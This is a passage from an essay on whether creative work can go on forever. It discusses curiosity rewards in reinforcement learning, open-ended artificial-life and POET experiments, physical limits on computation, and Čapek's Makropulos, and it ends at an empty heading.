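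Researchers are still working on this problem. *Random network distillation*, the method in Burda's paper, trains one network to predict the output of another with random, fixed settings. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar scenes, so the agent seeks them out, but static is always unfamiliar. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent of this kind with one that explores in pursuit of a goal. The first agent spent two to four times as long as the second in a room with a noisy screen, but the noise reduced its success rate only slightly more, by about 11% compared with about 8%.

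In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) returned to rewarding improvement. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of learning. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one. For static, the two errors are about equal on average, so the reward soon disappears.

In one test, a picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of another digit. The new method lost interest in both after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps and preferred the random pictures for a while. A third method kept preferring them.

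Hou and colleagues also ran several methods on a simulated car in a valley, dividing the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells. In the noisy version, one extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| What earns the reward | Cells explored without noise | Cells explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction (the new method) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
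| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Rewarding improvement made the agent much less vulnerable to noise, but several other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over the second method in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each figure averages only five runs and the results varied a lot.

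The agent's behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* looks much like boredom and recovery. Its reward gradually declined as it learned the part of the game it could reach. After about 20 million steps it entered an area it had never seen, and the reward rose sharply again. Schmidhuber's theory predicts this pattern, though the game's designers, rather than the agent, had created the new area.

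### What the theory leaves out

A much better learner should get bored with a simple world sooner. A mind that saw all three rules of the patterned lamp at a glance would get its 890 bits at once and have no reason to keep watching. But it could also be interested in things that bore everyone else, such as the digits of π. Schmidhuber suggests that Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is less obvious. People who have studied its principles tend to like it more.

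Schmidhuber's theory conflicts with Banks's idea that the galaxy's unknown contents are enough to keep his machines interested. Under the theory, the contents are interesting only if they have patterns that the machines can still discover. A list of a billion randomly scattered rocks would not interest them, because their positions have no pattern to discover.

In 2008 Schmidhuber's evidence about people was mostly anecdotes, such as the grin he noticed in the mirror while learning to juggle. He proposed experiments to test whether people enjoy a task most when their predictions are improving fastest, and stop enjoying it when their predictions stop improving. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people track their learning progress when they explore. That supports the theory as an account of what people choose to look at, but not necessarily of what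 they enjoy or have reason to value.

The theory has trouble explaining why people return to music they know by heart. Schmidhuber says a listener choosing the next song should avoid one she has just heard ten times in a row, but people go back to songs they have heard hundreds of times over many years.

Schmidhuber has a partial reply, because he distinguishes beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if the observer's description of it is short compared with those of similar things, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. So a familiar song can stay beautiful after it has stopped being interesting. However, the learner is rewarded only for shortening its descriptions, so beauty alone gives it no reason to play the song again.

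Schmidhuber also grants that someone may love a song because it reminds her of her first kiss, and sets such pleasures aside as a different kind of reward. This is a reasonable way to limit the theory, but it also limits what we can conclude from the bound. A pianist who has played the same Bach prelude every morning for thirty years is either still discovering patterns in it, which can't go on forever, or enjoys it for some other reason. In the second case, the finite supply of discoveries doesn't limit her enjoyment.

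A bigger gap is that the theory doesn't show why interest is worth having for its own sake. Schmidhuber argues that curiosity is useful because a learner who can explain the past is better at predicting the future, and so at solving problems that come from outside, especially when rewards for solving them are rare. That gives curiosity only instrumental value, which isn't enough for the asymmetry claim.

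The size of the reward is also a poor guide to how much a discovery matters. Suppose the patterned lamp keeps flashing. A learner who finds the three rules after 1,000 seconds gets a reward of 890 bits. One who takes 10,000 seconds gets about 9,890 bits, over ten times as much for the same discovery, because the rules now shorten a much longer record.

The reward also doesn't depend on what a discovery is about. The learner gets the same reward for finding a pattern in the serial numbers of bus tickets as for finding a law of heredity, if each saves 500 bits. Most people would rather spend their lives studying heredity, even if all discovery is good for its own sake, and the number of bits saved gives them no reason for that preference.

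## Artificial worlds: whether they keep producing new things

A learner that has mastered one world can stay interested only if something keeps supplying new things to learn. Banks stipulates that his Minds never run out of universes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to build much smaller worlds that keep producing new things. They write the rules, run the program and watch what appears.

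### A definition of open-endedness

An open-ended process goes on producing things that are both new and learnable to some observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this idea precise. In their definition, a system turns out a series of products, and an observer studies the early ones and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

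- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops studying will always meet something harder to predict than anything so far.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the series makes every later product easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research laboratory whose papers a student elsewhere reads in order. A student who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper would help with the next. With invented numbers, the student's errors might look like this:

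| Papers read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors rise along each row, which is novelty, and fall down each column, which is learnability.

A television that shows random static forever fails the test. The viewer soon learns the odds for each dot on the screen, and after that every frame is equally hard to predict, so there is no novelty. A television that keeps switching to a new, arbitrarily chosen kind of static also fails. Each channel is unfamiliar, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so the viewer can't learn. Schmidhuber's compression reward also rules out static, and Hughes and colleagues give a second version of their definition in terms of compression.

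Their definition doesn't mention interest. The observer decides what counts as an error, and so which features matter. For example, the student can ignore a paper's font. The observer has to make this choice before seeing the system, because otherwise she could ignore a dull series and count her own inventions instead.

Some very dull systems still meet both conditions. Suppose someone tosses a coin every day and records the result in a notebook, and each day's product is the whole notebook so far. If the error is the number of tosses the observer can't yet know, the errors are exactly those in the table. Hughes and colleagues could reply that anyone interested in something other than coin tosses would measure errors differently. But then whether the products are interesting depends on the choice of measure rather than on the two conditions.

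The definition rules out exhaustion, but it also allows each new product to add less novelty and worth than the last. Suppose each product adds half as much surprise as the one before, and these surprises add up for anyone who falls behind. That person's errors then approach a limit, like the series of works worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but the products still meet both conditions forever.

### Tierra and Avida

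In Tierra, an early artificial world created by Tom Ray, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors produce variants, which compete for memory and processor time. From a single hand-written program, Tierra evolved parasites that exploited other programs and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites, though Ray had designed neither (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*).

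Standish writes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that Tierra and a similar world called Avida produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out. He also measured whether Tierra's organisms were becoming more complex, which is harder than measuring their length. By his measure, if 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without changing what the program does, its complexity is about 60 instructions. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure gives random gibberish a score of zero.

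Standish analysed a run of six billion executed instructions. He gave longer programs proportionally more processor time, so that they could grow without a penalty. He then set the evolved programs against one another in pairs, sorted them into 26 types by how they behaved, and estimated the complexity of each type. Three of them show what happened:

| First appeared (millions of instructions executed) | Length | Complexity |
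|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 359 | 236 | 64 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34 |

The longest program in the run had 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types was more complex than the 80-instruction program at the start. Standish cautions that this wasn't an especially long run and that real complexity may take much longer to build up.

*Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* reports signs that Tierra settled too early into a stable state. Avida had milder extinctions and a more diverse population, so its evolution seemed less likely to halt. According to Standish, however, researchers have long recognised that neither world is open-ended. The usual explanation is that the organisms quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities.

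Chris Adami's group then made Avida's environment richer by setting the organisms a sequence of arithmetic tasks and rewarding success with extra processor time. The organisms became more complex, but people, rather than Avida itself, had created the tasks.

### Measuring continuing novelty

A world can produce new organisms without making them more complex, so researchers also needed a way to measure novelty. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* explains a set of statistics that Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed in 1998. A species that stays numerous for a long time is probably well adapted, so the researcher adds up its population over its lifetime and subtracts the part that could be due to luck. According to *Diversity Evolution*, researchers estimate that part with a "shadow" model, a comparison run in which being well adapted brings no advantage.

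The statistics measure how much adaptation there is, how fast well-adapted newcomers arrive, and how many species coexist. In the highest class of evolution, newcomers keep arriving and diversity grows without limit. Bedau found that neither Tierra nor Echo, another artificial ecosystem, reached this class. In the early 2000s, *Diversity Evolution* reported that every artificial system examined by then had limited diversity if it was creative at all, whereas life on Earth seemed to have no such limit.

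Life on Earth has also had long pauses. *Diversity Evolution* reports that the diversity of marine animals levelled off between about 540 and 300 million years ago, and that its growth has been accelerating since the Permian period ended about 250 million years ago. A flat stretch in a computer run lasting a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of a permanent ceiling, unless the researchers can explain why the novelty stopped.

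Counting new species doesn't show how they arose. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls Bedau's test the best available, though few researchers use it. But the paper also notes that the test treats all new activity alike. A cook can create new dishes by recombining old ingredients or by inventing techniques that make further techniques possible, and the count would be the same.

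Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, admit that the word "interesting" makes their description of open-ended evolution vague and subjective. They discuss a simple system by Arend Hintze that never stops producing new entities, though the entities are all statistically very similar. They also describe an attempt to measure interestingness in human technology by using a learning algorithm to find patterns in the stream of patents. A new group of inventions counts as interesting if it is distinct enough for the algorithm to detect. This standard is measurable, but the result depends on what the algorithm can detect.

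### POET: inventing the problems as well

Tierra's organisms changed while the rules of their world stayed the same. In Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the problems evolve as well. Each problem is an obstacle course in a flat, two-dimensional world, and each solver is a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. POET starts with one level course and one untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

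1. It picks courses whose walkers are already doing well and makes random changes to them, such as a higher stump, a wider gap or rougher ground.
2. It throws out the new courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers, and keeps the ones least like earlier courses.
3. It trains every walker on its own course.
4. From time to time it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
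5. When it has too many courses, it retires the oldest.

One walker learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. POET then created a version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET later moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349 after further training. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

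When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. A walker needed 230 points to solve a course, but on five such courses the best direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The new walkers typically stopped in front of the first serious obstacle, because they would lose 100 points if they fell over.

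POET's success weakens the contrast between solving and creating. It solved hard problems by inventing other problems that nobody had asked it to solve, with no way to predict which of them would help.

### How long POET lasted

The original POET could vary only a few features of a course. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these with a small neural network that draws the ground and can in principle draw any landscape. This required a new way to judge whether a course was different, since comparing stump heights no longer made sense.

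Their solution was to rank the walkers by how well they did on each course. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps. If a new course produces an unfamiliar ranking, it probably presents a new kind of challenge. This method works for any sort of world, though it needed about 82% more computation than the original method to produce similar results on the old courses.

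Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the new courses that POET created. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers produced so far, and if a walker eventually solved it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version's count was still rising at 60,000 rounds, when the experiment ended after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Its growth slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to solve.

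This is good evidence that the first plateau came from the limited choice of obstacles, since richer terrain kept the process going at least three times as long. But Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced version to level off too, once it runs out of courses its walker could physically cross. Because every course adds one to the count, the steady rise doesn't show whether the thousandth course was worth as much as the tenth.

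### Larger worlds and borrowed judgement

Hughes and colleagues discuss a much larger system called AdA, which trains an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, choosing those from which the agent can learn most. People watching the agent keep seeing new abilities at first, but the novelty starts to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues expect that AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computation. As with the billions of possible melodies, the number of variants is a poor guide to how long they stay interesting.

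Language models are another source of tasks. In Voyager, a system from 2023, a language model proposes its own goals in the game Minecraft, writes code to achieve them and saves the code that works to reuse later. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also suggested using models that generate video, such as Genie and Sora, to create a far wider range of simulated worlds. They proposed this as a research direction and had no results showing that novelty would continue indefinitely.

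They hope that language models could also judge what is worth exploring, because training on human writing gives the models some sense of what people find interesting. That would help with a problem in earlier worlds, which could easily fill up with things nobody cared about. But once a model stops learning, its standard for what is interesting stays fixed. Different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions, which suggests that this standard could be narrow.

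In 2026, Cao and Yang cited analyses which found that research ideas from language models are concentrated on recombinations of existing ideas. They also described DreamCoder, a program that extends its own vocabulary to a limited degree. It solves programming tasks, turns recurring pieces of code into new functions, and uses those functions in later solutions. It therefore gains new methods, but people still supply the tasks and the scoring. People also chose the subject for the Google DeepMind system that formulated and proved new rules about six-state Turing machines.

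### Why the worlds stall

Fixed rules are the most obvious explanation. Jiang and colleagues argue that a simulator with adjustable settings can contain an enormous range of tasks but can only offer the experiences it was designed to simulate. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three grades of novelty that make this more precise:

- **Exploratory novelty** fits the existing description of the world, like a faster walker in POET.
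- **Expansive novelty** requires a new description, but one that uses existing concepts.
- **Transformational novelty** requires a new concept.

The grades resemble Boden's distinction between exploring a style and changing its rules. The original POET could produce only exploratory novelty in its courses, because its designers had listed every feature a course could have.

Fixed rules don't always prevent new kinds of things from appearing, though. A single Turing machine with fixed rules and an endless tape can run every possible computer program. On Earth, molecules formed cells and cells formed animals without any change in the laws of physics. Packard and colleagues describe a simple imitation of this, an artificial chemistry by Hiroki Sayama. Its fixed rule scores groups of particles as well as single particles, so the number of possibilities rises sharply as larger groups form. The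 important condition seems to be that the products can combine into larger things that the rules then treat as new units.

An artificial world can also stop producing new things while many possibilities remain, because its criteria for success are fixed. Avida rewards organisms with extra processor time for doing tasks on a list, so once they can do every task, the reward no longer encourages them to learn another. Cao and Yang suggest keeping a varied population of explorers that preserve apparently useless concepts until someone finds a use for them. Enhanced POET partly avoids fixed criteria, because it includes each new walker when it compares courses. But it still rewards every walker for moving quickly from left to right.

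Some worlds may stop producing new things for lack of computation. In an artificial world called Geb, the complexity of the most complex individual grew only with the logarithm of the size of the world and of the organisms' neural networks, according to Packard and colleagues. Geb might have no highest level of complexity, but if making both ten times larger adds one unit of complexity, each further unit would require making them ten times larger again. A world with fixed rules and a fixed amount of memory must eventually return to an earlier state, though this may take far longer than anyone could run it.

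Researchers can't tell from a flat curve which of these explanations is right, so they have to change one thing at a time. AdA could handle a wider range of worlds when it was given either more tasks or a larger network, which suggests that its tasks and its capacity to learn were both limiting it.

### Moving and frozen ceilings

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, propose a way to tell whether a system is still extending what it can do. They define a "ceiling" as the most a system can reliably manage at a given time with its current resources, goals and structure. The same system might later rise above this limit, so it is not a performance ceiling.

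They estimate the limit as the hardest level at which the system solves at least 70% of problems. They then divide the change in this level by the time that has passed, to get what they call the ceiling drift rate. The following success rates are invented:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 85% | 72% | 40% | 10% |
| System A, two months later | 96% | 90% | 84% | 75% | 30% |
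| System B, two months later | 99% | 98% | 95% | 45% | 10% |

System A's ceiling has risen from level 3 to level 4, at a rate of half a level a month. System B has improved more on the easy levels, but its ceiling has stayed at level 3. Average scores would hide much of this difference, since A averages 75% and B about 69%, both well above where they started.

The problems come from a simulated workshop, in which a system combines materials and parts to build an object with certain properties. A program can generate new problems and check the answers automatically. Truong and Truong also compare each successful design's parts and sequence of steps with those of earlier designs. If the ceiling rises while the designs stay varied, they take this as real expansion rather than better use of a single trick.

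Difficulty in the workshop depends on how many steps, requirements and different parts a problem has, and on how much information is hidden. Anyone using the measure therefore has to decide whether a problem with more steps is harder than one with more requirements. A ceiling that stops rising could also mean that the test has run out of harder levels.

Truong and Truong propose a method but don't yet provide evidence about any particular system. They describe ceilings that rise in sudden jumps while the solutions stay varied, but they don't name a system that behaved this way, and they leave tests of AI agents to future work.

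### Whether a smarter observer would tire sooner

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but couldn't learn from them. An engineering student would find them new and could learn from them. A superintelligent alien with a vast knowledge of flight would understand every design but might find none of them new. In that case, the system would be open-ended for the student but not for the alien.

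In Go, similarly, an average player soon stops learning from a program that keeps improving, because its moves become too strange to follow. An expert can learn from it for longer. But an oracle that already knew perfect play, and judged each version only by its results against that play, would never find a new version surprising.

In other cases, a more capable observer stays interested for longer. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads increasingly difficult articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Eventually she forgets earlier articles as fast as she reads new ones. An article on the chain rule will make little sense to her if she has forgotten what a derivative is. A reader with a better memory could continue, at least until she had understood the whole encyclopedia. So a more intelligent observer loses interest sooner in a world that both observers can master, but stays interested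 longer in one that the weaker observer can't.

The extreme case is an observer who predicts as well as possible. Hughes and colleagues mention Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones. A world with no randomness and no outside input can surprise this observer only a limited amount. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates everything the world will ever show. The observer gives that program a probability of at least 1 in 2^1,000 from the beginning, so the probability it assigned to everything it has seen can never fall below that figure. Each bit of surprise halves this probability, so the total surprise can't exceed 1,000 bits, even if the world runs forever.

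An artificial world with short, fixed rules would become less and less surprising to an ideal observer. Random events would remove this limit on surprise, but they wouldn't necessarily add anything worth learning, as the notebook of coin tosses shows.

No actual mind could predict this well, however intelligent. The halting problem shows that no program can predict what every other program will do. One of Banks's Minds could write every law of a universe and still have to run it to find out whether anything in it ever comes alive.

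## The accessible universe: physical limits on making and experiencing

A mind that composes music or runs invented universes needs matter to store its work, energy to do it and time to finish it. A society could get more computing power by building better computers from the same matter, or by turning more matter into computers. Hutter notes that the first method stops at the best computer physics allows, and the second when no accessible matter is left. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the energy that computing requires among the limits on any superintelligence, and these restrict composing as much as problem-solving.

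### Storing, erasing and reaching

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits inside a region of space. For an object with radius R and total energy E (including the energy of its mass), the limit is

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

An object with the size and mass of a human brain can hold at most about 2.5 × 10^42 bits of information. Adding mass raises this limit until the object collapses into a black hole. Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the maximum information in any region is proportional to its surface area, so doubling the radius allows only four times as much. A mind of fixed size therefore has a limited memory, however cleverly it uses the space.

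Once its memory is full, the mind has to erase something to record anything new. Rolf Landauer, another physicist, showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, which lowers the memory's entropy, and the heat released into the surroundings makes up for that drop. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit. At that minimum, erasing a terabyte would take about as much energy as lifting a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimetres, so the heat limit matters only to a mind that plans to go on for an extremely long time.

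The third limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space, whose unknown cause cosmologists call dark energy. If the density of dark energy never changes, as the simplest theory holds, every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which a signal sent today will never arrive. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), put the horizon at about 18 billion light years. They calculated that in a little over two trillion years, nobody here could detect any galaxy outside our local supercluster. Even if the universe is infinite, a civilisation can use only a finite part of it.

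### Dyson's plan for endless thought

In *Time Without End* (1979), written before anyone knew that the universe's expansion was accelerating, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a creature is organised rather than what it is made of, and that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would think at half the speed but its experience would feel the same.

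A creature that has half as many thoughts per second, and uses half as much energy for each one, needs a quarter as much power. If the energy used per thought keeps falling, an endless series of thoughts can use a finite amount of energy, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 2.

However, a colder creature finds it harder to get rid of heat. At half the temperature it produces a quarter as much heat, but the most it can radiate into space falls to an eighth, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature stops thinking for long periods while its radiator goes on giving off heat.

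In his worked example, the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The table shows the results for a society that starts today at 300 kelvin (about room temperature). One unit of experience or energy is the amount the society would experience or use over a period as long as the universe's present age if it never slowed down.

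| Age of the universe | Temperature | Share of time awake | Experience since today | Energy used since today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's age | 300 K | All | 0 | 0 |
| 10^8 times today's | 0.3 K | 1 part in 1,000 | 396 | 7.2 |
| 10^16 times today's | 0.0003 K | 1 part in a million | about 40,000 | 7.92 |
| 10^24 times today's | 0.0000003 K | 1 part in a billion | about 4 million | 7.992 |

Experience grows without limit, but the total energy used never reaches 8 units. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the present human species would use about as much energy in total as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

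Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile if one eventually had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory can't grow forever, because a society has a finite number of atoms to build it from. He suggested an analog memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which a society could measure to more and more decimal places as the stars moved apart. This memory would have no maximum size, but it would grow more and more slowly, because each tenfold increase in the age of the universe would add the same number of digits.

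He hoped that the physical world would be inexhaustible, as Gödel had shown mathematics to be. If so, there would always be new worlds and someone to explore them.

### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Dyson's plan fails if dark energy is constant. Krauss and Starkman explain that the cosmic horizon then fills space with faint radiation at a fixed temperature, which works out at about 2 × 10^−30 kelvin. A creature can't stay colder than this without a refrigerator, which itself uses energy. The energy needed for each thought therefore stops falling, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson himself as saying that the plan doesn't work if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

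Krauss and Starkman also argue that the plan would fail in any universe that expands forever. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, but every alarm clock eventually breaks, and nobody can repair it if everyone is asleep. Cooling also becomes harder once the wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the body emitting it.

A computer can in principle avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasing data by never erasing anything, provided it works extremely slowly and stays in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature. But Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, because expansion eventually carries the rest out of reach. Its memory is therefore finite, and it must either erase old data or reshuffle the same data forever. They allow that reshuffling might be a kind of existence, "even nirvana", but they don't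 think it should count as life. It would also leave little room for creativity, since the mind could have only a finite number of different thoughts.

According to *The Beginning and the End*, Dyson replied that his core argument still works for analog computers. Krauss and Starkman's argument relies on a finite system having only a limited number of usable states, so the analog computer would probably have to keep growing as space expands. Nobody has designed one that could keep growing forever. Dyson had conceded in 1979 that he had shown only that his plans did not obviously contradict known physics.

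Krauss and Starkman set aside exotic effects of gravity, which leaves a gap in their conclusion. A civilisation that could create new universes and send information into them might escape the limits, though they consider this far more speculative than the rest of their argument. Even without new universes, they estimate that physics would allow civilisations to last more than 10^50 to 10^100 years.

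### Whether dark energy is fading

The best recent evidence on dark energy comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. In March 2025 its team published an analysis of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. volny.centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the DESI data alone are compatible with constant dark energy. When the team added measurements of exploding stars and of radiation left over from the early universe, the data favoured changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue of exploding stars. If dark energy is constant, chance would produce a 2.8 sigma discrepancy about once in 200 trials and a 4.2 sigma discrepancy about once in 37,000. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before claiming a discovery.

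Astronomers still disagree about how strong the case against constant dark energy is. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a later result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. But in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI's full five-year analysis should appear in 2027.

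Weaker dark energy would not necessarily give life an endless future:

| What happens to dark energy | What it would mean for life |
|---|---|
| It stays constant | The horizon and the minimum temperature limit the total amount of thought |
| It weakens, but expansion keeps accelerating | A civilisation can still reach only a finite region |
| It fades until expansion stops accelerating | Dyson's plan becomes possible again, if he is right about analog computers and Krauss and Starkman are wrong about the other obstacles |
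| It fades and the universe collapses | Time runs out |

Schilling describes the collapse of the universe as a remote possibility. Some physicists have hoped that a collapsing universe would supply enough energy for infinitely many thoughts in its last moments. Dyson calculated that a mind using a finite amount of energy couldn't speed up fast enough to do this, and Lloyd found that the number of computing steps during a collapse would probably be finite.

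### How far 400 bits go

Lloyd also estimated how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) elementary operations (such as flipping a bit) per second. Over the age of the universe, this comes to about 10^120 operations. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

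These totals are small compared with the number of things a mind could make. A memory of 400 bits has 2^400 possible states, or about 2.6 × 10^120. Even if every operation since the Big Bang had put this memory into a new state, it would not have reached them all. A 500-bit memory would have reached fewer than one in 10^30 of its states.

Four hundred bits can hold only 50 characters of plain text. A tune of 134 notes drawn from Riehl and Rubin's eight pitches takes slightly more than that. So even a computer made of the whole observable universe could not have listed every such tune.

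The future may do little to change this. Suppose dark energy is constant and a civilisation converts all the matter inside its horizon into energy. By Landauer's limit, that would be enough energy for very roughly 10^122 bit erasures at the minimum temperature, which is fewer than the number of possible states of a 410-bit memory. Operations that erase nothing could add to the total, but each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a few more bits would be enough to exceed the new total.

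The same limit applies to solving problems. Checking every arrangement of stones on a full-size Go board one by one would take more than 10^172 operations. Perfect play at Go may still be possible, because a good method can skip most of the arrangements, as the proof for checkers did.

Most of the 2^400 states are gibberish, but sensible works are also very numerous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. This suggests there are around 2^400 plausible passages of 400 letters, about a short paragraph each. Time and energy would run out long before anyone could write or read them all, though a reader might run out of interesting ones much sooner.

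### What happens if time doesn't run out

A mind of fixed size, however, would eventually repeat itself even with unlimited time, if a fixed rule determined each of its states from the one before. Three lamps that can each be on or off have eight possible states, so under such a rule they must repeat a state within eight steps and then go round the same loop forever. A 400-bit memory would also repeat, though it could take up to 2^400 steps.

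Poincaré's recurrence theorem extends this idea to systems that change continuously, such as gas in a sealed box. An isolated system with fixed energy and limited volume will almost certainly return arbitrarily close to its earlier state. A universe that expands forever doesn't have to, because its volume isn't limited. A mind sealed in a box would eventually repeat its whole life of composing, and it wouldn't notice because its memory would have returned to the earlier state too.

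A mind could avoid repeating itself for longer by staying in contact with something larger. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) studies this in small artificial worlds made of two rings of cells, called the organism and the environment. Each cell is 0 or 1, and a rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. An isolated organism with w cells and a fixed rule must repeat within 2^w steps.

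Under these definitions, an organism shows unbounded evolution if its sequence of states, or of rules, continues without repeating for longer than is possible for an isolated organism of the same size with a fixed rule. It shows innovation if no such isolated organism could produce its sequence of states. An organism is open-ended only if it meets both conditions, which no isolated organism can do.

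In the most successful version, the organism's rule changed at each step, depending on the organism's current state and rule and on the state of the environment. For organisms with seven cells, larger environments gave better results:

| Size of the environment compared with the organism | Runs that were open-ended |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 0% |
| Equal | 1.06% |
| Twice as large | 4.39% |
| Two and a half times as large | 5.34% |

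Random changes to the rule worked much less well. Fewer than one run in 100,000 was open-ended at this size, and the organisms eventually only switched between all 0s and all 1s.

The definition of "unbounded" is weaker than the word's ordinary meaning. A seven-cell organism qualifies if it runs for more than 128 steps before its sequence of patterns starts to repeat. But the organism, its rule and an environment of 14 cells have 2^29 possible combined states, so the whole system must repeat within about 537 million steps. The organism also still has only 128 possible patterns, which it shows in a new order. Contact with a larger system postpones repetition, but avoiding it forever would require an environment that never repeats or a mind that keeps growing.

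### Endless or too large to finish

If dark energy is constant, the asymmetry claim is literally false for any civilisation in our universe, because a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of new works and experiences. The same limit applies to new proofs, so physics gives creative work no advantage over problem-solving. If dark energy fades, the claim depends on whether Dyson's plan would work despite Krauss and Starkman's other objections.

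But a finite supply can still outlast the person using it. A reader can die with thousands of books in the local library still unread, and a civilisation that ran out of energy after 10^100 years would likewise leave nearly all possible music unwritten.

A defender of the asymmetry claim could therefore argue only that there are too many possible works to finish. This is much easier to defend, since a few hundred bits are enough to make it true. But there are also too many mathematical problems to finish, so the weaker claim doesn't distinguish creating from solving. The defender still has to show that later works would be worth making in a way that later solutions would not.

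## Elina Makropulos: whether an endless life must become boring

Nobody could ever hear all the possible music, but a person might still stop wanting to hear more. Something like this happens to Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček later turned into an opera. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. She has since lived for more than three hundred years under a series of names with the initials E.M., and has become a famous singer. By the time of the play, she is indifferent to everything. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose of the elixir and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

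The philosopher Bernard Williams built an argument on Elina Makropulos's story in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He gives her age as 342 and says her body stayed at 42, though *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) points out that she is 337 in the play. Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. He thought the same would be true of any human being who lived long enough.

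### Williams's dilemma

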